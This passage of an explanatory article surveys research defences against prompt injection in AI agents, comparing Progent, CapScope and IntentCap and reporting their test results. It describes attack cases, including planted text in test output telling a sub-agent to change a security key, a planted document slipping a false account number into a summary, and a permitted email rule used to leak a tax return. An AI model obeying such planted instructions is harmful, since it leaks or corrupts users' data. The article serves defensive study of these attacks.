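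With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent prevented very few attacks, because the model already resisted nearly all of them, and it stopped the agent from completing more than three-quarters of the tasks it otherwise completed. For most users, that loss would far outweigh the added protection. But the attack was an old one that newer models have probably learned to resist, so the test understates what Progent might prevent. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how well Progent would work with a user there to correct the rules.

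Ma and colleagues found similar losses on the same tasks, with completion falling from 46.7% to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two teams share three members, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Some of the AgentDyn researchers also built DRIFT, a rival to Progent, although DRIFT did poorly in their test too.

### Harm within the rules

Even a perfect check of tool names and arguments can permit a harmful action. In the folder task, the agent may write to `summary.txt`, and Progent doesn't check whether the summary is true. As with CaMeL, a planted document could put a false account number in the summary. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope both attacks on the agent's text and attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

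The rules can also be broader than the task. Rule 3 lets the agent read the tax return, which it doesn't need to summarize invoices. Suppose the user also wants the summary emailed to a business partner, and a new rule allows email to that address. The agent could then send the partner the tax return, because the rule checks who receives the email but not where its contents came from.

Narisetty and colleagues suggest that a monitor could also check where the data behind each argument came from, but they warn that it can't detect how a model turned hostile text into an innocent-looking value. Two designs from September 2026 try to make permissions more precise. One gives each agent its own permissions, and the other restricts where each value may come from.

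### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

Programming agents often have a main agent that plans the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents. Under a single policy, they all have the same permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a case where this is dangerous. One sub-agent runs a project's tests and another corrects the code. An attacker has planted a false notice in the test output, with an instruction to change a security key in an ordinary source file. The policy has to allow changes to source files so that the code can be corrected, which means the sub-agent that read the notice can also change the key.

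Their harness, CapScope, gives each agent its own permissions:

1. A model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts what the whole task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and freezes it as an upper limit before any agent opens a file.
3. When the main agent delegates a job, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The harness grants only those within the limit.
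4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent that made it.

So the sub-agent that runs tests can't change the key, but the one that repairs the code can. CapScope also follows links to find a file's real location and checks each part of a combined command separately. Unlike Progent, it does not let a model propose wider permissions after reading untrusted text. A user can approve an exception, but the researchers turned off this option for their tests.

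They used five small Python repairs, five places for the planted text and one model, qwen3.5-flash. With three trials of each combination, this gave 75 runs for each of four arrangements:

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack worked | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of dangerous actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
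| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list was almost useless because the attacks used ordinary project actions that the list didn't mention. The researchers chose such attacks deliberately, so a list like this would do better against cruder ones. In the last two rows, separate permissions reduced the successful attacks from 33 to 3 without reducing the number of repairs any further.

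All three remaining attacks came through a file of project instructions that agents load automatically. The researchers attribute such failures to permissions wider than the job needed, or to planted text that influenced how the main agent delegated the work. Only two of the seven failed repairs happened because the upper limit left out a necessary permission. In three others, the repair worked but the run timed out. CapScope took more than twice as long as an unrestricted agent, partly because the model often repeated calls that the harness had blocked.

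The results may not carry over to large projects, where it is harder to predict what a task will need, and the researchers did not test attacks designed specifically against CapScope. CapScope also does little to protect privacy. An agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy private data between them, and search commands can look outside the folders the agent may read. A permitted test command runs whatever code the project contains, so CapScope also needs a sandbox.

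### IntentCap: each value from its proper source

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a system that controls which source may supply each part of an action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the result as one new issue, or task entry, in a named GitHub project. The PDFs may supply the text of the issue, but only the user may choose the project. A rule that allows the agent to create issues can't express this difference unless someone writes the project's name into it.

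IntentCap recognises four sources:

| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, chosen files, destinations and approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure to follow |
| Tool descriptions | The available tools and the form of their arguments |
| Files and tool results | Values, such as the figures in a table |

A model drafts a short-lived permission for each action, and a deterministic check traces each part of the permission to its source. If a user asks an agent to create an issue in one project and hidden text in a PDF names another, the check finds no matching words in the user's request and refuses the call. It would also catch an innocent error, such as the agent mistaking a table heading for the project's name. The permission to create the issue expires after one use.

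This resembles the labels in FIDES, but applies to each part of an action separately. It could help when a user pastes in a stranger's text, as in Anthropic's February exercise, because the prototype does not accept destinations or approvals from pasted documents. That works only if the system can identify which words the user pasted. Because the prototype is this strict, the user would probably have to confirm paying a bill whose account number is only in the file, as with the payment rules discussed earlier.

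Zheng and colleagues tested the check by replaying recorded events from four benchmarks. It accepted no unsafe actions across 3,746 events, and its permissions covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, the check accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events that it should have refused (94%). Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from keeping the sources separate. But replaying events with known sources is much easier than protecting a working agent, whose model may mix text from several places. The researchers leave tests of adaptive attacks and attacks on a complete agent, as well as measurements of delay, to future work.
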